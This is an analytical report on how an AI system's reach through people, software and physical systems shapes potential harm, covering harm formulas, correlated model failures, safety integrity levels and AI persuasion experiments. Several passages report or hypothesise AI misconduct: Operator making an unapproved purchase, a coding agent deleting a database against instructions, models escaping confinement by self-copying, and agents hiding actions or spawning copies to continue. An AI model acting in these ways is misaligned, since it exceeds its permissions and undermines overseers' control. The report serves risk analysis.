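# Scope of action as a risk factor: how an AI's reach through people, software and physical systems determines potential harm

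## What an AI's scope of action is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's scope of action is everything it can change in the world, directly or through others, in a given deployment. It depends on both the model and what people have connected it to, so the same model can do much more harm in one deployment than in another.

A large language model is an AI that produces text in reply to text, like the ones that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose one occasionally confuses two entries in a list because their names look alike. A shop uses the model to answer questions on its website, and a customer gets the opening hours of the wrong branch. A law office connects it to an email account, and it sends a confidential file to a stranger. A facilities manager lets it set a building's thermostats, and it turns on the heating in the medicine store instead of the meeting room. An army uses it to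 propose targets, and it lists the wrong house. The model is the same in all four cases and makes the mistake equally often, but the cases differ in where the mistake ends up and whether anyone can catch it.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much a single failure can damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate a computer much as a person would, describes the scope of a system's permissions as where "abstract capability turns into blast radius".

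### Capability, affordance, permission, context

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) starts from the effects that AI systems have on the world and works backwards to their causes. Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, uses several of that paper's definitions. Loss of control here means that people can no longer adequately direct or stop an AI system.

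Two of the terms describe the system itself: its capabilities are what it can do under ideal conditions with full resources, and its propensities are what it tends to do in real use. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, usually refused to write harmful or discriminatory content, though users found ways to make it do so. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, it had the capability to write such content but a propensity not to. Propensities are much harder to establish than capabilities because they require a representative sample of all the settings in which people might use the system, while one success in any setting proves a capability.

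The remaining terms describe the system's surroundings. An affordance is a resource or opportunity the system can use to affect the world, such as internet access or an email account. A permission sets how far the system may use an affordance. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that has the technical access to read a social media site but lacks permission to post there. A system may also have permission to post but no connection to the site, so it can't use the permission.

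A permission narrows an AI's scope of action only where something other than the system's own compliance enforces it. Stix and colleagues recount a case in which Operator, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on websites, bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before any purchase, but Operator had the means to pay, and nothing outside the system blocked the order. Buying things was therefore within its scope despite the rule, because scope covers what a system *can* change.

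Deployment context, the last of these terms, is the environment a system works in together with the use it is put to. Stix and colleagues show why both matter with an example of two AI systems in the same armed forces. One scans and transliterates archival documents, and the other works inside a targeting system. A rule that looked only at the environment would treat them alike because both are military. Stix and colleagues count only the second as high-stakes, since a mistake by the first leaves a misspelt name in a file, while a mistake by the second may kill someone. Looking only at the use would also be insufficient, because summarising documents carries higher stakes at an intelligence agency on the eve of a war than at a travel agency. A system's context can also change. If an analyst later feeds the transliterated archive into a system that looks for suspects, the misspelt name has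 consequences it did not have before.

Stix and colleagues focus on an AI system's surroundings because researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, which lesser skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. An organisation that deploys a system can, however, find out today which accounts the system holds. Stix and colleagues still think a framework based on capabilities would be ideal if the science could support one. Many developers already take that approach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the research, Amazon, Magic and xAI tie their safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, while Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context and adapts its measures to the use.

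Connecting a tool to an AI system can add skills as well as access, so the system is less separate from its surroundings than the definitions suggest. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which also includes standing instructions and any attached databases. They argue that new affordances don't change the full range of what a system could do, only how much of that range it can exercise. But a tool usually comes with written instructions, and language models learn from what they read. A system whose instructions include the manual for a hacking program may therefore gain skills that the bare model lacked.

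Writers also define "capability" and "affordance" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes executing code and altering permissions as capabilities, and reserves "affordances" for a system's components and design. Something Apollo treats as a feature of the system's surroundings can therefore count as a capability in this framework.

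### Why autonomy is a separate matter

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Some tools only read or analyse, while action tools let the agent change something outside itself, such as by sending a payment or deleting a file. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, states that the model determines an agent's propensity, or tendency to misbehave, and that the available tools determine whether this tendency becomes a harmful action.

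Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four dimensions, which keeps an agent's independence separate from how dangerous it is. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, from none (A.0) to full (A.5). Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and causally affect it (E.0 to E.5). Goal complexity runs from no goal (GC.0) through a single goal pursued directly (GC.1) to open-ended goals that the agent sets for itself (GC.5). Generality runs from no ability in any domain (G.0) through mastery of one specific task (G.1) to the whole range of human cognitive work (G.5). They rate four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 without tools; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car.

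| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, no tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy. AlphaGo chooses its moves with no human help, but the worst it can do is lose a game. ChatGPT-3.5 has less autonomy than AlphaGo but greater efficacy, meaning it has more effect on the world. The Waymo car has the highest efficacy of the four systems but a narrower range of skills than Claude or ChatGPT-3.5.

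Efficacy is the dimension closest to scope of action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's impact within its environment as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and the environment as simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through human intermediaries) or physical. Each scale runs from one to three, and the efficacy score is the sum of the two grades minus one. A system that can only observe scores zero. The method is crude, because complete control of a simulated world and slight control of a physical one both score three, although only the second can physically injure anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as rules of thumb and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be added.

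They also stress that a profile describes a specific deployment. The same model can have a very different profile once a developer adds tools or builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users. The number of people a system reaches is also part of its scope. Sharkey and colleagues list the extent of distribution first among the factors that determine a system's affordances.

Autonomy still affects the risk because it determines how many human checks lie between an output and its effect. A system that proposes targets to an officer has little autonomy, but its scope of action includes the deaths that result if the officer approves its proposals. Letting the system fire without approval may barely widen that scope, but it removes the last human check.

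### Three channels

A channel is a route from an AI's output to an effect. Sharkey and colleagues list the places outputs can go as a monitor and the person looking at it, a robot's motors, a piece of software such as a program that runs code, or another language model. These fall into three channels, depending on where the effect occurs. An AI can act through people, who believe or do something because of its output; through software, when an output changes a file, an account or a network; and through physical systems, such as heating, vehicles or weapons. An effect often involves more than one channel. A command to a thermostat passes through software before it changes the temperature of a room, and an email sent by an agent has little effect until someone opens it.

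The software channel fits poorly into Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. An agent that empties a bank account has not acted in a simulation, relied on a human intermediary or moved a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude with tools mainly in the mediated environment, but add that it can shape the world more directly through computer operations. This report needs a separate channel for those operations.

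Definitions of an AI's scope of action tend to leave out what it can do through people. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) proposed that lawmakers might single out systems that can manipulate their physical environment, because only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm, or systems that make decisions without a human rather than merely making suggestions. Both criteria are workable in law, but a chatbot meets neither. It can still cause physical harm indirectly, for example by recommending the wrong dose of a drug to someone who then takes it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, cites a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT as a sign that informational outputs cause real harm. The suits are allegations, and a court may find that something else caused a death, but they show that injury from text is no longer hypothetical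 for the companies involved. The study argues that agents add a link between output and execution.

The difference between an AI that advises and one that acts depends on how carefully a person reviews the advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. The difference is large if the client thinks about each recommendation, but it almost disappears if the client accepts them all unread.

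"Through others" needs a limit, because otherwise every event near a computer would fall within some AI's scope. Under the framework for classifying AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, there must be a clear link between the harm and the system's behaviour. If a child dials a random number and runs up a large phone bill, that is not an AI harm merely because the phone contains an AI assistant. A recruitment tool that discriminates by ranking applicants by name does have a clear link to the harm.

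### Wide access with little skill, and the reverse

Even a simple AI system can have a wide scope of action, because scope does not depend mainly on skill. The Dutch Tax Authority used risk-prediction software to look for welfare fraud, as reporters revealed in 2018. According to CSET, the software wrongly identified thousands of families as fraudsters and treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor; families lost their childcare benefits and fell into debt. The software could not hold a conversation or plan anything, but it affected these families because the tax authority acted on its results.

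Other cases are similar. Drawing on reports in the AI Incident Database, CSET concluded in October 2025 that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with model capabilities, and that many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems. This may be partly because simple systems have been in use for longer and in more offices. Incident reports also cannot cover harms that would require a skill no deployed system yet had. But they do show that a system needs very little competence to cause damage by mistake. A system that can delete records may delete the wrong ones because it is bad at its job. Skill matters more for harms that need many correct steps in a row. Even for the gravest risks, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

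The opposite case is a highly skilled system with almost no access. Sharkey and colleagues analyse it by dividing capabilities into three nested sets. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position. For example, a language model might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but able to browse the web. It can find a calculator online, so adding the numbers is a reachable capability but not a contextual one. A model that is saved on a disk and that nobody has loaded has no contextual or reachable capabilities, however much it could do when running.

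Now suppose that researchers confine such a model to a single terminal where they talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but a sufficiently capable system might manipulate the researchers into granting it more, such as internet access. On the definition used here, its scope of action is never zero, because it can influence the researchers who read its output. How much further its scope extends is uncertain and depends on how well AI systems can persuade people who know what they are dealing with.

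Isolation may also be hardest to maintain for the systems that most need it. Sharkey and colleagues expect capable and expensive models to attract thieves, and very capable ones to be better at escaping confinement by copying themselves elsewhere. Capability and access are defined independently, but they would then tend to rise together in practice, because whoever steals a model can connect it to anything.

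## How reach determines the severity of harm

The same error rate can cost an AI system's owner a few dollars or a few million. The difference comes from a handful of quantities, and multiplying them gives a rough estimate of the loss to expect:

H = n × r × p × h × (1 − v) × T

H is the net loss. The table explains the other symbols, with values for an invented case in which a company uses copies of an AI agent to pay its suppliers.

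| Symbol | Meaning | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of copies running | 1,000 |
| r | actions each copy takes per hour | 20 |
| p | share of actions that go wrong | 1% |
| h | average loss per faulty action | $500 |
| v | share of the loss that people can undo | 80% |
| T | hours until someone stops it | 2 or 48 |

Together the copies make 20,000 payments an hour, of which 200 go to the wrong account or for the wrong amount. At $500 each, the wrong payments add up to $100,000 an hour. The company gets 80% of that back, so it loses $20,000 an hour. If someone notices and stops the copies after 2 hours, the company has lost $40,000. If the fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Sunday evening, 48 hours later, it has lost $960,000.

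Halving n, r, p, h or T halves the loss. Raising v, the share recovered, from 80% to 90% also halves the loss, because the share that stays lost falls from 20% to 10%.

Of the six factors, p depends most on how the model behaves. The others depend largely on the deployment and can change much faster. Engineers may need months to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. In an afternoon, a manager may raise the average loss from $500 to $50,000 by moving the agent from invoices for office supplies to invoices for construction machinery. The expected loss would then be ten times higher than before the engineers began.

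The unit need not be money. An operator could count injuries or deleted records instead, and for deaths v is zero.

T has to be defined carefully because stopping a system does not always stop the harm. Stix and colleagues use "persistence" for the difficulty of interrupting a harm, which includes both preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions and interrupting the process that its earlier actions began. For the payment agent, the actions and the process end at the same moment. But if an agent has published a hospital's patient records, people may go on copying them long after the hospital switches it off. T should then run until the copying ends, and it may never end.

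### Where the product misleads

The formula treats the six factors as independent, which they rarely are. For example, recovery usually gets harder with time. Suppose the company can recover 80% of a wrong payment within 24 hours of sending it but only 20% after that. Stopping the agents after 2 hours still costs $40,000. Stopping them after 48 hours costs $2.4 million instead of $960,000, because half of the wrong payments are more than a day old.

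The product also grows without limit, while real losses reach a ceiling, an effect called saturation, so the formula overestimates large losses. If the agents pay from an account that holds $500,000 and the bank allows no overdraft, the wrong payments cannot exceed $500,000. At 80% recovery, the net loss cannot exceed $100,000, however long the agents run. Extra copies of an agent may also add no harm, since deleting a file that is already deleted does no further damage.

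The opposite happens where a system has spare capacity. If a town has ten water pumps and needs six to keep up the pressure, residents may not notice the loss of three, but the fifth failure does far more harm than the first four together.

Adversaries cause the most serious error in the estimate, because p and h are averages over ordinary use and an attacker does not act at random. Suppose the payment agent's average mistake costs $500 but it has authority to pay up to $250,000. An attacker who gains control of it will pay the maximum into an account from which nobody can recover the money, probably on a Friday evening. Four such payments cost $1 million, more than all 1,000 copies lose by accident in 48 hours.

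An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore provides little assurance against attacks. To estimate the harm from attacks, an operator has to consider how much damage the worst available action would do, which depends directly on the system's scope of action.

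### Copies that fail together

The formula also gives only an expected loss, which can be the same for many small accidents and one enormous one. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a controller that runs the boiler, and each controller has a 0.001 probability of failing in a given year. On average, one controller fails each year, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared fault. But independent failures would usually affect only a few buildings in any year, while a shared fault would make all 1,000 controllers fail together about once in 1,000 years.

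| | Independent failures | One fully shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in a year | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A repair firm with two engineers can handle heating failures that occur independently. A fault shared by all the buildings would probably leave the firm with little work for many years and then, if it struck in winter, with a thousand unheated buildings on the same day.

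Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a fault. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) studies such failures in the digital control systems of industrial plants. Its definition requires both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. The beta factor method, a standard way of estimating the risk, assigns a fraction β of each unit's failures to a shared cause. If β is 1% for the boiler controllers, the chance that all 1,000 fail together is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is still about a hundred times the chance that even ten fail independently.

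The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that the potential for common-cause failure often makes a deficiency at a plant substantially more serious. Its database of common-cause failures also includes cases where two or more components had deficiencies that would have made them fail if they had been needed.

Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, meaning that they come from errors in specification or design and are present in every copy. On control systems in general, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, cites a study of 34 incidents in which more than 60% of the failures originated before the equipment entered service (IEC, 2022).

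Copies of an AI model share every flaw in the model. They usually fail at different times because they receive different inputs, but a single event can trigger the same flaw in many copies at once. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, for example, every copy of a payment agent might misread the total. An attacker who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to the rest.

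### Whether different models fail independently

Buying models from several companies may not solve this, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

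Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can make some of the same mistakes without sharing a hidden fault. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and adjusted for each model's error rate and for how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other models. On their scale, zero means no more shared failure than chance and one is the maximum. The pairs whose writing was most alike in its underlying patterns averaged 0.167. The least alike pairs averaged 0.086, which is about half as much shared failure but still more than chance.

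*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. The correlation is less dramatic than it looks, because some of it reflects surprises that nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 50% chance, for example, will always be wrong in the same direction, because they face the same outcome.

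Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job and correctly rejected. But when one model misjudges an applicant, other models are more likely to do the same, so applying to many firms helps that applicant less than it would if the firms' judgments were independent.

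Shared errors also weaken the checks people put around an AI. If a second model reviews the payment agent's work and independently catches 90% of its mistakes, 20 wrong payments an hour get through instead of 200. If the reviewer misses half of the mistakes because it has the same flaws as the agent, at least 100 get through. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 AI agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. It warns that if the agents share one language model, this apparent variety could become "a single hidden bet", and suggests using several models and adding calculation programs that do not depend on a language model.

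Models can be more varied without being worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. But competing developers train on much the same public text and have little reason to look for such models.

### Tight coupling

Harm can spread between connected units even if they don't share the same fault, as they would in a common-cause failure. In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts interact in ways their operators do not foresee. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. In such systems, a trivial fault can grow into a disaster. Perrow added that safety devices sometimes make matters worse,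 because they add more parts that can interact.

Suppose the payment agent's mistakes empty the company's account on the morning wages are due. The payroll program cannot pay the staff. A second program, which monitors contracts, detects several missed payments and cancels the company's orders for raw materials, so the factory stops. Apart from the original error, every program has done what its designers intended. If a clerk had to approve cancellations the next morning, the company would have a night to find the mistake. Removing the clerk saves money on ordinary days but makes the programs more tightly coupled.

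If each fault in such a cascade causes m further faults on average, the total is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below one. One initial fault therefore leads to a total of two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. If each of those ten faults costs the same, the payment agent's $40,000 loss becomes $400,000. When m is one or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade continues until someone stops it or nothing is left to fail. Faster cascades leave people less time to intervene, and in automated trading, for example, they may have very little.

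Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable is probably too strong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run complex, tightly coupled operations and still rarely suffer catastrophes. But these organisations make safety a large part of everyone's work. A company that connects an agent to its accounts to save on staff is unlikely to do the same.

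Drawing on Perrow, Stix and colleagues define high-stakes deployments as those where a malfunction would have severe effects, and where complexity and limited time to respond would help it escalate. They advise organisations to check for possible cascades even in deployments that seem ordinary, including cascades through connected systems that contain no AI.

### Reliability in proportion to consequence

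Safety engineers have long demanded more reliability from equipment whose failure would do more harm. Their best-known method is the safety integrity level, or SIL, in the international standard IEC 61508. A level applies to a safety function, a specific job such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a tank reaches a set limit. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the function, decide how often society would tolerate it, and divide the first frequency by the second.

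| Level | Risk reduction | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

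In an example from the IEC, a machine would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80, to one death in 800 years, must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 1. If the same accident would kill a hundred people, regulators might tolerate it only once in 50,000 years. The function would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3.

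Other standards start from the consequence. Redmill describes a guideline for car software that sets the level by how much control the driver would lose. A fault that is only a nuisance gets level 0, a distracting one gets level 1, and one that makes the car uncontrollable gets level 4. A British defence standard also limits how reliable anyone may claim a single safety function to be. If the consequence would be catastrophic and the required probability is low enough, designers must add a second function, however good they believe the first to be. The second function is useful only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

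AI systems fit this scheme poorly. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, while SIL 4 allows roughly one dangerous failure in 100,000 years. Accuracy counts all errors per decision and a SIL counts only dangerous failures per hour, but the gap remains after converting them to the same measure. One copy of the payment agent makes 20 decisions an hour at 99% accuracy, so it makes an error every five hours. If only one error in 1,000 were dangerous, its dangerous failure rate would still be 20 times the highest allowed at SIL 1, the least demanding level.

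Even if an AI system were much better, it would be hard to prove that it met a level. Redmill says that testing cannot establish very low failure rates for software in any practical amount of time, so the levels mainly set how rigorously engineers must develop it. Careful development makes faults less likely but cannot prove that a system meets its target. It gives even less assurance for AI, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns (*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, 2026).

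Standards bodies are only beginning to address this. A technical report by ISO/IEC (2024) covers, among other arrangements, using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. For the payment agent, the safety function could be a short program that blocks any payment over $10,000 to a new account. Engineers can check such a program far more thoroughly than the agent, and it limits harm whatever the agent does. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The draft third edition adds a clarification on AI to its scope. In May 2026, IEC registered the final text of the draft's second part for formal approval.

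### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Engineers base safety integrity levels on accidents they can describe and count, but researchers studying loss of control over AI systems have mostly had to work from imagined scenarios. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, only 12 of which described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and two involved an engineered pandemic. One each involved a war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

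Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 by severity, meaning how many people are harmed and how badly, and by persistence. They then proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. Operator's unwanted purchase belongs here, as does a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and people recover them slowly after taking them offline.
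- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. It contains the four extinction scenarios.

The boundary between the first two is a loss of about $1.4 billion. In a 2011 assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues chose this threshold, the highest of the department's economic thresholds, and adjusted it for inflation. The department's threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, so an AI that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would cause a national-level event by the department's standard but only a deviation by Apollo's.

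The positions on the graph come from estimates of economic loss. About half of these rest on published figures for similar disasters and half on rough calculations by Stix and colleagues. They argue that loss is a reasonable proxy for both severity and persistence, because disasters that hurt more people usually cost more, as do longer blackouts and recessions. But they use the same estimate for both axes, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show harms that are severe but not persistent, such as an explosion that kills thousands in a second, or harms that are minor but permanent, such as a small privacy leak that nobody can reverse.

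The scale is also logarithmic, running from $1 at zero to $550 trillion at 100. The payment agent's $960,000 loss scores 41 and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, though the threshold is about 1,500 times the loss. Money is a poor measure of some harms. The same flood costs less in a poor region than in a rich one, even if it kills more people. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work might use health or wellbeing instead. *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter, presents an alternative from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a grid with one axis for the number of people and generations affected and another for the degree of harm to each, from imperceptible to crushing.

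None of the 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" does not refer to the AI failures seen so far. This shows how researchers use the phrase, not that large failures are more likely than small ones, since people who write scenarios tend to choose notable disasters.

### Whether propensity matters more

One could argue that developers should concentrate on an AI system's propensities rather than its reach. On this view, a system that never misbehaves will harm nobody, whatever accounts it holds, while one determined to do harm will look for ways around its limits.

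The objection is partly right, since the formula gives an H of zero when p is zero, but nobody can show that p is zero. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a million is harmful, testers need about three million trials that resemble real use, with no failures. The 1,000 payment agents make three million payments in 150 hours. Even if the true rate were one in a million, they would take a harmful action about once every 50 hours, and whether that matters depends on what the action can affect.

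Solving alignment would not be enough to prevent harm either. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, from what they call pure malfunctions, which they expect to occur occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. They also argue that once AI systems have enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, most paths eventually lead to one. They base this stronger conclusion on a theoretical map of possible futures that assigns no probabilities, so the bad paths may be unlikely even if there are many of them. But a small risk accumulates if nobody removes it. For example, a 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century.

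The objection is strongest for systems that can change their own circumstances. Random errors leave the other factors unchanged, but an agent that wants to continue might hide what it has done, which lengthens T, or start more copies of itself, which raises n. Stix and colleagues accept that future systems might persuade people to grant them more access or get around restrictions in unforeseen ways. For such a system, a bad propensity does more harm than p alone indicates, and limits on access reduce harm by less than the formula suggests.

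For most systems, an operator can measure and change reach more easily than the propensity to cause harm, and how low that propensity must be depends on reach. An error rate that is acceptable in building controls may be intolerable in weapons. If one mistake could kill a million people, keeping the expected toll below one death a year requires a yearly chance of that mistake below one in a million, which no test of an AI system could currently demonstrate. Stix and colleagues conclude that people should refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

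## Acting through people: persuasion, dependence and recruited help

An AI system may change what people believe or how they feel, which can later affect how they vote or look after themselves. It may also get them to do something it cannot do itself, such as changing a setting on a server it has no access to. The harm depends on how many people the system reaches, how many of them go along with it, and what those people can do.

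### How far a conversation changes minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, recruited 76,977 British adults to chat online with one of 19 language models. In each chat, the model was instructed to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

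On average, a conversation shifted agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing. A shift on this scale doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. Someone who moves from 40 to 50, for example, has gone from mild disagreement to indifference, and may do nothing about it.

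Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving them personal details about the people they were trying to persuade raised their persuasiveness by less than half a point, although many writers had feared that AI would win people over by tailoring its arguments to such details.

Persuasion doesn't require a very large model either. The researchers had a small model write at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the reader's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which roughly matched a 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Models this small can run on a laptop, where no AI company can see what people do with them.

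The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is probably because a model that makes a great many claims gets more of them wrong. The false claims do not seem to be what changed people's minds, because a model told to invent its evidence was no more persuasive.

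### Competing with professionals

These experiments did not show whether AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. A website paired each of 6,923 participants with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In the first three experiments, the conversations were again about politics, and the control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

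The strongest human competitors were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose which issues everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could reread their conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point.

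| Persuader | Number | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

None of the estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

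AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The website may have exaggerated the gap by blocking copying and pasting, which kept the debaters from using prepared passages as a real campaigner would.

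Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong (correlation 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Readers therefore provide little protection against a persuasive system's factual errors, so its accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it.

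In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to raise donations for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. After each conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person relative to the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

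That is about three times as much. The AI clearly had the larger effect, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The sums were also tiny and came out of a bonus for taking part, so the result may not apply to a request for £100 of someone's savings.

### What limits persuasion outside the laboratory

The participants were paid volunteers, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Most people who receive a political message haven't volunteered and won't spend 14 minutes reading. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to chat with its AI, 1% stay for a full conversation, and the AI shifts those people by 13 points. The average shift across the million is then only 0.13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this lack of attention perhaps the most important obstacle to AI persuasion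 in practice.

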